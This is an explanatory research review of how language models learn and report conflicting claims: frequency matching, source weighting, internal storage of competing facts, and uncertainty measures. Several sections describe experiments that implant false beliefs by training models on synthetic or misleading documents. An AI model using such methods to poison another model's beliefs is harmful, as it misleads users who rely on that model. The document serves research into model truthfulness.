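The same effect can make a chatbot look better at finding the truth than it is. Suppose 30% of documents give a bridge's true opening year and the other 70% are spread evenly over ten wrong years. A model that matches these frequencies gives the true year a probability of 30% and each wrong year 7%, so the true year is its most probable answer. If all the wrong documents gave the same year, that year would be the most probable answer, at 70%. Krestnikov found a similar difference when his 86-million-parameter models wrote out their most probable solutions to test problems. Models trained with random errors solved 52.8% correctly, compared with 35.5% for those trained with consistent errors.

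### Random errors and consistent errors

The table shows the pair accuracy and the summed shares for the four model sizes in the main experiment.

| Parameters | Random errors, pair accuracy | Random errors, correct share | Consistent errors, correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

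When the errors are random, the 86-million-parameter model assigns 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer, 9 points more than frequency matching predicts. Pair accuracy is 37 points above its supposed chance level, so it overstates this preference about fourfold. When the errors follow one consistent false rule, the correct answer's share is 48.8%, which shows no preference for the truth. The small shortfall below 50% comes mostly from length, because the false solutions are slightly shorter and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities. For solutions of equal length, the share is 49.3%.

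A weak model spreads some probability over answers it never saw, and the sum counts all of it as wrong, so the low shares for small models do not mean that these models favoured falsehoods. Krestnikov estimated the size of this effect by training models on a related corpus with no wrong solutions. The correct share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million, so the measure is not very informative for the smallest models.

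Results were similar for a second corpus, in which each problem had either a right or a wrong solution. At 86 million parameters, the model preferred the correct solution 59.4% of the time when errors were random and 50.1% when they were consistent. Krestnikov also trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and tested them on new problems. These models preferred the correct solution 54.5% to 56.8% of the time with random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% with consistent ones. The preference did not grow with model size over this range.

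In one exception to this pattern, a false rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. The correct share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters, even though each problem had only one wrong answer. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so models may still favor correct answers over some consistent errors.

### What gives the correct answer its advantage

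A model can learn the rules behind correct solutions from thousands of other problems, but it can't predict a random error. To test whether predictability matters, Krestnikov made the choice of error depend on the last digit of one number in the problem, a pattern that the larger models could partly learn. The correct share then fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. The models may have shifted towards the false pattern or only become less confident about the correct answer, and the saved data aren't enough to tell which. Between the correct answer and the wrong answer that the pattern selected, the correct one still had about two-thirds of the probability.

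The paper's title refers to a stronger explanation, argued in an earlier version, that training favours the truth because it is easier to compress. A short set of rules describes every correct solution, whereas a model has to store random errors one by one. Krestnikov's main evidence was that pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79% when he used two false rules instead of one. But the summed share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the rise came from splitting the probability between two wrong answers. A second experiment, with increasingly elaborate false rules, had the same problem. Krestnikov has withdrawn his claim to have shown a compression mechanism and now treats compression only as the motivation for the work.

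The results that held up come from one preprint by a single author, on small models and mainly on mathematics. He published the checks that disproved his earlier claims, which makes the remaining results more credible, but nobody has yet shown that they hold for models the size of current chatbots.

For the bridge, neither 1912 nor 1913 follows from a general rule, so a model has to memorize both. The true year should have little or no advantage unless related facts in the corpus point to it. Krestnikov's closest test with factual text used 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, half altered by a consistent substitution that turned every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". The models gave the original paragraph a higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs. These figures show no sign of a preference for the truth, though they are approximate because the altered paragraphs were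 about 28 characters longer on average.

### Changing the proportions

The most direct test of case B would be to train models on factual claims in several proportions, such as 90:10, 70:30 and 50:50, and then measure the probability they assign to each claim. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, but Krestnikov's paper contains two partial substitutes.

One experiment varied the proportion of solutions that followed a consistent false rule and measured how often a model with 3.5 million parameters ranked the false solution above the correct one.

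| Correct to false solutions in the corpus | False solution ranked higher |
|---|---|
| 50:50 | 52.8% |
| 40:60 | 72.2% |
| 30:70 | 85.3% |
| 20:80 | 90.4% |

The rankings follow the majority even when the majority is wrong. However, a model would produce the same ranking whether it gave the majority answer a probability of 51% or 99%, so this experiment can't show whether the model matches the frequencies in its training data or exaggerates the majority.

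On about one problem in seven, the model ranked the correct solution above the false one, although matching the 30:70 proportion exactly on each problem would have put the false solution first every time. A model could likewise match the shares well on average over many disputed bridges and still rank the years wrongly for some of them. These models also had to learn only one proportion of right to wrong solutions, whereas a chatbot would need a separate proportion for each disputed fact.

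The other experiment measured probabilities. Krestnikov gave each problem one correct solution and one, two or four solutions with random errors, then calculated the correct share for models with 86 million parameters.

| Wrong solutions for each correct one | Frequency matching predicts | Measured share | Measured share, answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
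| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

The share of correct answers falls as wrong solutions become more common, but it stays well above the frequency-matching prediction. Frequency matching is therefore a reasonable first approximation here, but an answer the model can work out has an additional advantage. This advantage should be smaller for dates. The results come from only two training runs for each proportion, and Krestnikov does not claim that the advantage grows as errors become more common.

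A further experiment addresses whether a model can learn a proportion from examples that each show only one outcome, just as each document gives one year. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on prompts that asked for random draws from mathematical distributions. In one version, each training example contained a single draw. The models' outputs moved closer to the requested distributions, including types that were not in the training examples. But the prompts specified the distribution, so the models didn't have to infer it from scattered documents.

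### Two universities for one person

Krestnikov's experiments measured what models output. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) examines where conflicting claims are located inside a model. The researchers wrote Wikipedia-style biographies of 2,000 invented people. They wrote two biographies for each of 1,000 people, differing only in the person's university or employer, and one for each of the other 1,000. They then continued training four existing models, with between 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, on these texts. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model without the contradicting biographies.

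They gave the models prompts such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" and examined each layer with the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the two copies behaved alike until layer 40, and their predictions of the next word became steadily more certain. After that, the entropy of the comparison copy's prediction continued to fall towards 0, while the other copy's entropy rose towards 1. The other three models also became less certain in their last few layers.

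An even split between two universities has an entropy of 1 bit, so if the researchers measured entropy in bits, frequency matching would produce a value close to 1. Such a value is only indirect evidence of frequency matching, though, because entropy doesn't show which words received the probability.

The conflict was much harder to see in the most probable answers. Each model's most probable answer came from the second biography for about half of the 1,000 people. A user who saw only that answer would see one university for each person and no sign that the training data also named another.

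Pham and colleagues then took the people for whom a model gave the second biography's claim and tried to make it give the first biography's claim instead. Replacing the output of one attention layer with the comparison copy's output changed the answer for 21% of these people in GPT-2 XL and for 59% to 67% in the other models. Their most reliable method amplified fivefold the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the desired answer. This worked for 84% to 99% of people, depending on the model.

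These results show that the models had usually stored the claim they did not output. In case B, a chatbot that answers "1912" may likewise have 1913 in its parameters. But the researchers already knew both answers and used them to select the heads, whereas a chatbot would need to find the second answer by itself.

A single set of components that handled every conflict would make disputes easier to detect. Pham and colleagues looked for one by selecting attention heads that were important for at least half of the people. Intervening on these heads alone changed 5% to 52% of the answers, depending on the model. They conclude that separate groups of heads probably retrieve the competing claims and that the stronger signal determines the answer. Their search was fairly coarse and left out the MLP sublayers, so a shared mechanism could still exist.

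The experiment only set one biography against another, so it did not test whether a 70:30 split would produce signals of proportionate strength. The models also learned the biographies after their original training, and they may store conflicts learned at that stage differently.

The same interventions were less effective on real facts, even though the researchers had again trained the models on both answers. Amplifying the 30 heads changed between 48% and 78% of these answers. Pham and colleagues suggest that the models' original training data already contained both answers, in proportions that nobody controlled.

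### Disputed and changing facts

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models give more varied answers about disputed and changing facts than about settled ones. It sorted facts by their edit histories. A fact counted as settled if nobody had edited it in Wikidata and as changing if it had more than one edit. Disputed facts came from Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects in which editors had reversed each other's changes. The dataset has 2,500 questions about settled facts, 2,495 about changing facts and 694 about disputed ones.

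The researchers sampled ten answers to each question from three instruction-tuned models with 7 billion parameters and grouped the answers by meaning. They then calculated semantic entropy, a score meant to be higher when the answers differ more in meaning. The questions included some without any accompanying text.

| Type of fact | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 17.71 | 11.49 | 10.43 |
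| Changing | 17.35 | 11.74 | 11.09 |
| Disputed | 18.97 | 12.42 | 10.40 |

Disputed facts had the highest score in Llama 2 and Mistral but the lowest in Qwen2, by a negligible margin. Changing facts scored slightly lower than settled ones in Llama 2. According to the abstract, the models show more internal conflict about changing and disputed facts, but these figures only weakly support that claim.

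The comparison has two weaknesses that could hide a real difference. First, the models answered only 9% to 13% of the settled questions correctly, so they were probably guessing at most of them. Guesses vary, which raises the score for settled facts even though the sources agree. Second, the score depends on the wording of answers, because it averages the negative logarithm of each group's probability, and a longer answer usually has a lower probability. The ordinary entropy of ten samples can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, so scores above 10 do not measure variety of meaning alone. Marjanović and colleagues found that the scores were not related to how popular a subject was or how often its facts had changed.

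The study found a clearer difference when it gave the models a passage containing an answer. Llama 2 switched to the passage's answer for 78% of settled facts, 61% of changing facts and 64% of disputed ones. The other two models also switched least often for changing facts. Several stored answers may compete with a new one, but the study's statistical model explained only about 14% of the variation.

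### How much text the minority claim needs

Pan and colleagues provide evidence about more recent systems. They asked 32 models questions with disputed answers, such as when Mother Teresa was born. They also counted how many documents in a public web corpus supported each side of every dispute, then estimated how these counts related to the models' answers.

An increase of one standard deviation in the number of documents for the common account was associated with a 10-point fall in failures but a 14-point rise in answers that gave only one account. The same increase for the less common account was associated with a 15-point rise in answers that gave both. A model therefore seems to be helped to report the dispute by more text on the less common account, while more text on the common one mainly helps it give a single answer.

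Most developers don't publish their training data, so the counts are only a stand-in for what the models were trained on. The results also can't show whether it is the number of minority documents or their share that matters, because adding minority documents raises both if the number of majority documents stays the same.

Larger models gave both accounts more often, but they also gave only one account more often. From the smallest Qwen3.5 model (2 billion parameters) to the largest (397 billion), the proportion of answers with both accounts rose from 2% to 32%, and the proportion with only one rose from 17% to 59%. For 19% of the questions, none of the 32 models gave both accounts.

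The models had learned some of the accounts they left out of their answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers rose by 14 percentage points with reasoning enabled, even though it still had no documents to consult. In the two smallest Qwen3.5 models, reasoning slightly reduced the share of complete answers. In some cases, a model's reasoning treated one account as the consensus and dropped the other.

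### From stored proportions to a chatbot's answers

Post-training narrows the range of answers a model gives, as studies cited in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) found. The narrowing can persist even when a user asks for variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave a model target distributions in the prompt and asked for 200 answers for each. Whenever the target called for more than one answer, a single answer made up over 94% of the replies. Swapping the two probabilities in a 70:30 target changed which answer the model gave but never produced a 70:30 mixture.

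The answer models give most often is not always the most common one in text. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word choices in 96 categories, such as vegetables. The leading answer made up 63% of replies on average, compared with the 12% expected if the models had sampled words in proportion to their frequency in text. Among the words the models gave, the leading answer was the most common in text in only 14 categories. "Potato" is more common in text than "carrot", but only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers were "potato".

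*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) studied a similar effect in stories written by OLMo 3. Stories containing any of 11 unusual words, linked to recurring characters such as a lighthouse keeper named Elias, made up 3.8% of the stories in post-training. They made up fewer than one in a million of all training documents, but had a disproportionate influence on what the model wrote. The choice of a vegetable or character has no correct answer, so these results may not carry over to dates, but they show that a chatbot's output can differ greatly from the proportions in its corpus.

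The words before an answer can change the proportions, as with the guidebooks and newspaper articles. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes small models trained on pairs of statements that were either both true or both false. After a false statement, the models gave less probability to the true answer they had memorized for the second statement.

### How much of the 70:30 split survives

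In a base model, the ratio of the probability of 1912 to that of 1913 will probably be near 70:30 on average, if the model has learned both dates and the prompt resembles its training texts. When Krestnikov split the training data evenly between the correct answer and one false answer, the results mostly stayed within a few points of 50:50, and when the proportions changed, the rankings followed the majority. For a particular bridge, the probability of 1912 could still be far from 70%. Some probability will also go to years that no document gives, because models recall even well-documented facts imperfectly.

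A post-trained chatbot is likely to answer "1912" nearly every time. The year 1913 may still be in its parameters, as the second university usually was in the models Pham and colleagues studied. A prompt that asks for competing dates or allows time for reasoning may get the chatbot to mention 1913. Asking the same question ten times probably won't, so consistent answers are poor evidence that the chatbot's sources agreed.

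## Whether a model weighs sources by reliability or only counts them

A model that matches frequencies counts every document equally. A historian researching the bridge would give more weight to sources that make fewer mistakes and less to documents that copy others, because copies increase the number of texts making a claim without adding evidence for it.

### Three independent sources and ten copies

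Suppose the bridge opened in either 1912 or 1913, nothing else favours either year, and every source is right 80% of the time. A source gives 1912 with probability 0.8 if the bridge opened that year and 0.2 if it didn't, so a report of 1912 favours that year by 4:1. When sources are independent, so that one source's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, their odds multiply.

Three local historians work from different records and all arrive at 1912. Each favours that year by 4:1, so together they favour it by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64:1. One newspaper reports 1913, and nine others reprint its story. The reprints would give 1913 whether or not the first newspaper was right, so all ten together favour 1913 by only 4:1. Dividing 64 by 4 leaves odds of 16:1 for 1912, a probability of about 94%.

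But ten of the thirteen texts give 1913, so a model that matches frequencies gives that year a probability of 77%. If the ten newspapers had each investigated independently, the count of texts would be the same, but the odds in favor of 1913 would be $4^7$, or more than 16,000 to 1, and 77% would be far too low.

Reliability matters as well as independence. A source that is right with probability $r$ contributes odds of

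$$\frac{r}{1-r},$$

so one source that is right 95% of the time (19:1) outweighs two that are right 80% of the time (16:1). A source that is right half the time contributes nothing.

Next-token prediction trains a model to predict the corpus, including its copies. The best forecast is 77% for 1913 if the next text is drawn from these thirteen, but 76% for 1912 if it comes from a new, independent source, since $(16 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.2)/17 \approx 0.76$. Developers often remove duplicate documents before training, which brings the two forecasts closer. Without the nine reprints, three of the four remaining texts would give 1912, and frequency matching would assign that year a probability of 75%. However, a search for identical text would miss a reprint that another journalist had reworded.

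Training somewhat favors treating sources differently. If one source's claims usually match what other documents say, learning those claims also lowers the loss on the other documents. Several experiments from 2023 and 2024, on models that are now old, tested whether models learn to distinguish sources this way.

### Formal style and correct spelling

Li, Cao and colleagues (*Formality is Favored*, 2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting versions of each person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. They put one version into five texts in one style, such as newspaper reports, and the other into five texts in another style, such as novels. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on all the texts, they measured how often it gave the version in one style a higher probability than the version in the other. A score of 50% would mean style made no difference.

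| Styles compared | Version in the first style ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Newspapers and novels | 63.9% |
| Scientific reports and novels | 61.8% |
| Newspapers and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific reports and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspapers and scientific reports | 50.3% |

When the texts didn't conflict, the model also learned faster from those written in a newspaper or scientific style. The preference for newspapers over social media was stronger in larger models in the Pythia family.

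The test sentences were short and plain, so they might have favoured the more formal texts. Li and colleagues checked this by rewriting the test sentences in the style of a novel, and newspapers still scored higher than novels, by 64.8% to 35.2% on average. But the score for birth dates fell from 80.1% to 57.0%, and the score for subjects of study rose from 63.7% to 83.5%, so the figure for any single attribute depends heavily on the wording of the test. The scores also show only which version ranked higher, not how much probability the less formal version kept.

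To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues wrote texts that began with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. The newspapers formed two groups, which made conflicting claims about every person. For some people, the researchers added texts without a newspaper's name and varied how many agreed with each group. For the others, the training data included only one text from each group. When the added texts supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference between them. As the support became more lopsided, the model increasingly favoured the better-supported group, even about people for whom there were no added texts. The same happened when the groups differed only in whether an issue number was below or above 1,000.

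The preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when Li and colleagues added texts that supported both styles equally, and it reversed when the added texts supported the novels by nine to one. They conclude that models favour texts whose features are associated with agreement with the rest of the data. The experiments make this a plausible explanation for the preference for formal writing, but the researchers only fine-tuned models on artificial biographies and did not test how the preference arises in pretraining.

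Agreement with the rest of the training data is a poor measure of a source's reliability when that data contains copies. The nine reprints would make the newspaper that first gave 1913 look well supported and the three historians look like outliers. A model that learned to weigh sources this way would still be counting texts, because it would use the counts to judge which sources are reliable.

### Sources with a record of being right

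In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Each chatbot had one description labelled "TechNews" and one labelled "BusinessNews", and the two sources had different track records. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained unlabelled descriptions that matched one of the two sources. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

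| Share of unlabelled descriptions that matched TechNews | Share of test answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

In the last row, neither source was more reliable, so the 60% gives a rough idea of how noisy the results are. In the row above, TechNews was wrong a quarter of the time, but the model repeated its description in 92% of answers. A user reading those answers would have no sign of TechNews's mixed record.

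In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a source's past reliability affects what a model later learns from it. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two other random strings, which represented its source. In the first stage of fine-tuning, they trained the model on these definitions and on separate questions and answers about the renamed people. The answers always matched the definitions from one source and never those from the other. In the second stage, they trained the model only on new definitions from both sources, all of them correct.

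The model then answered more questions correctly about people whom the reliable source had defined. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions. The loss on the definitions was almost the same for both sources, so the model had learned to predict both kinds about equally well but used the reliable source's definitions more when answering questions. The effect became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

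Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested less consistent sources. When each source was right half the time, its name made no difference. When the reliable source was right about 95% of the people and the unreliable one about 5%, the model used the reliable source's occasional false definitions more than the unreliable source's occasional true ones. This is reasonable when there is no other evidence, but it means the model can learn errors from a source that is usually right.

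Contrary to the other results, the model did better on definitions from a source it had never seen before than on those from the reliable source when the researchers asked directly who a string stood for. They couldn't explain this, although the model did better on the reliable source's definitions when they combined the two stages of training.

After the first stage, the parameter adjustment for a reliable definition was closer in direction to the adjustments for the related questions than the one for an unreliable definition was. This is probably why learning a reliable definition also improved the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the usual training procedure, which adjusts the parameters after each small batch of examples, may encourage this alignment. The effect weakened with larger batches, but the model's overall performance also got worse, so that test is inconclusive.

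They also trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's activations which source had defined a person. It failed with the standard word order, so the model was probably not recalling each definition's source when it answered. If a chatbot weighs sources by the same mechanism, a reliable source could make it more likely to answer "1912" without the chatbot being able to tell the user what that source was.

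### One invented fact in 40,000 documents

A more recent paper, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), found little sign that models weigh sources. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on false claims, for example that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. For each claim, another language model wrote about 40,000 documents in which the claim was true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then tested whether Llama repeated the claim, used it in related tasks and kept to it when challenged.

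Researchers tested the effect of credibility by attributing the information in the documents to well-known people and institutions, to invented but believable ones, or to nobody in particular. The three versions worked equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language made the documents less effective on some tests, but it also made them more generic, so the reason for the drop is unclear. Whether the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another mattered much more.

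Differences between the experiments may explain why these results differ so much from the earlier ones. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, five texts competed with five others on the same question, so a slight advantage for one style could decide which version ranked higher. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim and competed only with what Llama had already learned. With the more plausible false claims, 10,000 documents already had a strong effect, so a famous institution could add little at 40,000.

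The experiments also differed in whether the model could learn a source's reliability during fine-tuning. In those by Krasheninnikov and Berglund it could, because a source's name predicted whether its statements would match the rest of the new data. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, the name of a famous university predicted nothing, so Llama would have needed to learn during pretraining that statements from such a university deserve more weight. Li and colleagues tested preferences from pretraining, and their finding on formal writing agrees with the slight weakening that Slocum and colleagues saw with everyday language. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varied competition, quantity and a source's record one at a time.

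All 40,000 documents about a claim expanded on the same few-paragraph description. Like reprints, they should count as one report, but the model's answers changed as if it had strong evidence.

Exact copies of a claim affect a model less than paraphrases do, at least for some uses of the claim. When Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each chatbot's description, it behaved as described in at most 6% of tests, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. With 300 paraphrases, it did so in 17%. Slocum and colleagues found that more varied documents made little difference to how the model answered direct questions but helped it use the claim in related reasoning. The weaker effect of exact copies offers little protection against rumours, since people usually pass them on in their own words.

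### Sources in the prompt

Weighing sources is easier for a chatbot that searches the web than for a model in pretraining, because the chatbot receives the competing documents together, usually with their addresses, and can compare them before it answers. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) points out that documents in pretraining carry no label naming their source, and that a model seldom sees two documents on the same subject side by side. Judging documents in a prompt is therefore a different ability from weighing them during training, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

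Ahdritz and Kleiman tested whether models weigh sources by reliability, using invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. They generated documents about them in the style of sources ranging from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to a fan fiction website, gave each document a matching address, and told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. These are the failure rates of three models from 2024 and 2025 when the unreliable document was fan fiction.

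| Documents in the prompt | Failure | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction only | Answers instead of abstaining | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| *Britannica* and fan fiction, which disagree | Doesn't give *Britannica*'s answer | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| *Britannica* and fan fiction, for a summary | Includes the fan fiction's claim | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

The models could identify the better sources when asked, but they often didn't use that judgement. One of Gemini's summaries described fan fiction as creative writing, then included a grant programme that only the fan fiction mentioned. The middle row shows that a model can favour the better of two sources, but the top row shows that it may still repeat a bad source when there is no competing one.

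Repetition also distorts judgements within a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting statements about invented people, places and products, each attributed to an invented source. Eleven models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference, a mistake that treats copies as additional evidence. Fine-tuning reduced the effect by up to 79.2%, and the models kept at least 72.5% of their original preferences between sources. Developers can therefore train a model to discount repetition within a prompt.

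### Labelling training documents with their source

Sources are hard to distinguish in pretraining without labels, so developers could add labels. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each document's web address before its text. A page about Tim Cook might be a biography, a financial report or a joke, and the address helps a model tell these apart. A final phase of training ensured the models also worked without addresses. The models learned faster and did better on later tests, and adding a real or invented address to a prompt could steer their output.

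Tests with addresses scrambled into meaningless codes suggested that the labels help mainly by letting a model group documents from the same source, not by conveying the sites' reputations. Grouping is useful for weighing sources because a model has to recognize a source before it can learn how often that source agrees with others. But the labels don't expose copying, since ten newspapers that reprint one story have ten different addresses.

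Labels can also make a model depend on them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial texts that followed known formal rules, so the researchers could measure how well a model identified the rules behind a text. Models trained with labels did this less accurately than models trained without them when prompts were short, and about equally well when prompts were longer. This could matter for a question such as when a bridge opened, because the prompt is short and users rarely begin it with a web address.

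When a user's question has no label, a model still needs a way to choose between guidebooks and newspapers that disagree, even if labels work perfectly. Ahdritz and Kleiman think more capable models trained with labels could learn the kind of judgement their test requires, but the labelled models so far have been small and lacked modern post-training.

### When nearly all the sources are wrong

Most sources agree on a common misconception, as they do on the guidebook's misprint in case A, so the corpus contains little evidence against it. The misconception has the same advantage as the consistent false rules in Krestnikov's experiments.

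Judging sources by their record could reinforce a common misconception. If most of the corpus repeats the misconception, sources that repeat it look reliable to the model, and a source that corrects it looks unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and misunderstandings could mislead models in this way.

A false claim is easier to detect if it contradicts other things the model has learned. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. The model used the false law in physics problems, but it identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. False claims were generally easier to implant if the model had assigned them a higher probability before training.

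When TruthfulQA appeared in 2021, the largest models generally did worse than smaller ones on its questions about common misconceptions. A larger model learns its training texts more accurately, including their shared mistakes. The test is now mainly of historical interest, because its questions have been public long enough for developers to train models to answer them.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tests the effect of training a model on a false story that circulated during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but only 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text. They then asked for summaries, opinions and public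 briefings about the fires, using 12 prompts for each of three training runs.

| Training text | Answers that claimed arrests for arson |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Only 100 passages, less than 2% of the training text, told the story. Ten of the twelve prompts didn't mention arson, but they produced 13 of the 15 false claims. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the three runs with misleading posts produced 5, 2 and 8 false claims. The passages had also been added to the model's training recently, whereas an established misconception appears throughout a corpus, sometimes next to its correction.

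In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on a thousand statements for each of several false capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In a direct comparison, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in at least 95.8% of cases. The researchers then asked yes-or-no questions about groups of cities and used a fixed rule to infer a capital from the answers. The inferred capital was the false one only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it was for models trained on true statements. The repetition had changed the direct answers much more than the answers to related questions, so a conflict between the two could reveal some false claims that look certain when a user asks about them directly.

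The bushfire story was harder to detect with a simple check. With further training, the models stopped giving the figure of 183 but still said that police had arrested people for arson. The models also learned the story when Tian and Rizoiu kept the misleading wording but corrected the number to 24, so a test that looked only for the false number would have missed it.

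## How to tell missing knowledge from disagreement among sources

Suppose a base model gives 1912 and 1913 a probability of 50% each as the year a bridge opened. Perhaps half of the documents give each year and the model has learned the split. Or perhaps every document gives 1912, and the model has retained only that the bridge opened in one of those two years. Entropy, the usual measure of spread, is the same in both situations:

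$$-0.5\ln 0.5 - 0.5\ln 0.5 = 0.693 \text{ nats}.$$

A chatbot should respond differently to missing knowledge than to disagreement among sources. If it reported two competing dates for a year it only half remembers, it would be inventing a dispute. Repeating the question doesn't help tell the cases apart, because a model split evenly between two answers would give each about 500 times in a thousand attempts in either case. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, states that for language models in general, neither the probability of an answer nor the entropy of its tokens can separate missing knowledge from disagreement in the data. A measure of how familiar the model is with the subject might help, although a famous name can distort it.

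### Semantic entropy

One widely used measure of spread is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Two answers belonged together if each implied the other, which a second language model judged. They then added up the probabilities in each group $c$ and calculated the entropy over the groups:

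$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c).$$

If a model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of sampled answers in each group can replace $P(c)$. Semantic entropy is 0 if all ten sampled answers are "1912", and 0.611 if seven are "1912" and three are "1913". Semantic confidence uses the same grouping but depends only on the largest group.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change from one attempt to the next. For example, a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets may correctly answer KRAS G12C in one attempt and answer KRAS G12D in another. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, semantic entropy distinguished right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy based on exact wording.

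Most questions in these datasets, which cover subjects such as trivia, biology and arithmetic, have one accepted answer. When a model's answers varied, it was therefore usually a sign of missing knowledge, and a measure could do well without identifying the cause. Farquhar and colleagues say that they don't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, and that methods that did so would be a useful extension.

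The grouping can also make compatible answers look spread out. When Llama 2 was asked about the launch of BSkyB's digital television service, some of its answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The method put these in separate groups because the year doesn't imply the day, so it wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) criticizes semantic entropy because a model that gives the same wrong answer five times scores 0, which makes the answer look reliable. The paper concludes that the measure reflects only randomness in the data and misses a lack of knowledge, whereas Farquhar and colleagues describe the errors they detect as caused by a lack of knowledge. Both descriptions are too narrow. The half-forgotten bridge and the disputed one have the same high semantic entropy, the first because of missing knowledge and the second because its sources disagree. But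 the criticism is right that a score of 0 doesn't establish that a model has learned the answer.

### Questions with several right answers

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to such measures when spread has causes other than missing knowledge. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set had a single right answer. The second had several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third was the first question with so much context removed that nobody could answer it without asking what it meant. People checked all the questions.

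The researchers then ran 16 measures of uncertainty on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. For each measure, they rejected the most uncertain answers first and scored the measure by how much the quality of the remaining answers improved. A score of 1 means the order of rejection was the best possible, and 0 means it was no better than random.

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
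|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 measures did worse in both of the harder conditions. A model that answers "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half is right every time, but its semantic entropy is as high as it was for the two bridges. Tomov and colleagues (2026), cited by Goloburda and colleagues, found in theory and in experiments that such measures can become almost useless when the data themselves contain spread.

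Neither of the harder conditions quite matches case B, because they allow more than one correct answer, whereas the bridge opened only once. The results show that spread among answers is a poor indicator of error when more than one answer is acceptable. They also suggest that spread would be similarly unreliable for documented disputes, although this was not tested.

### Predicting two answers at once

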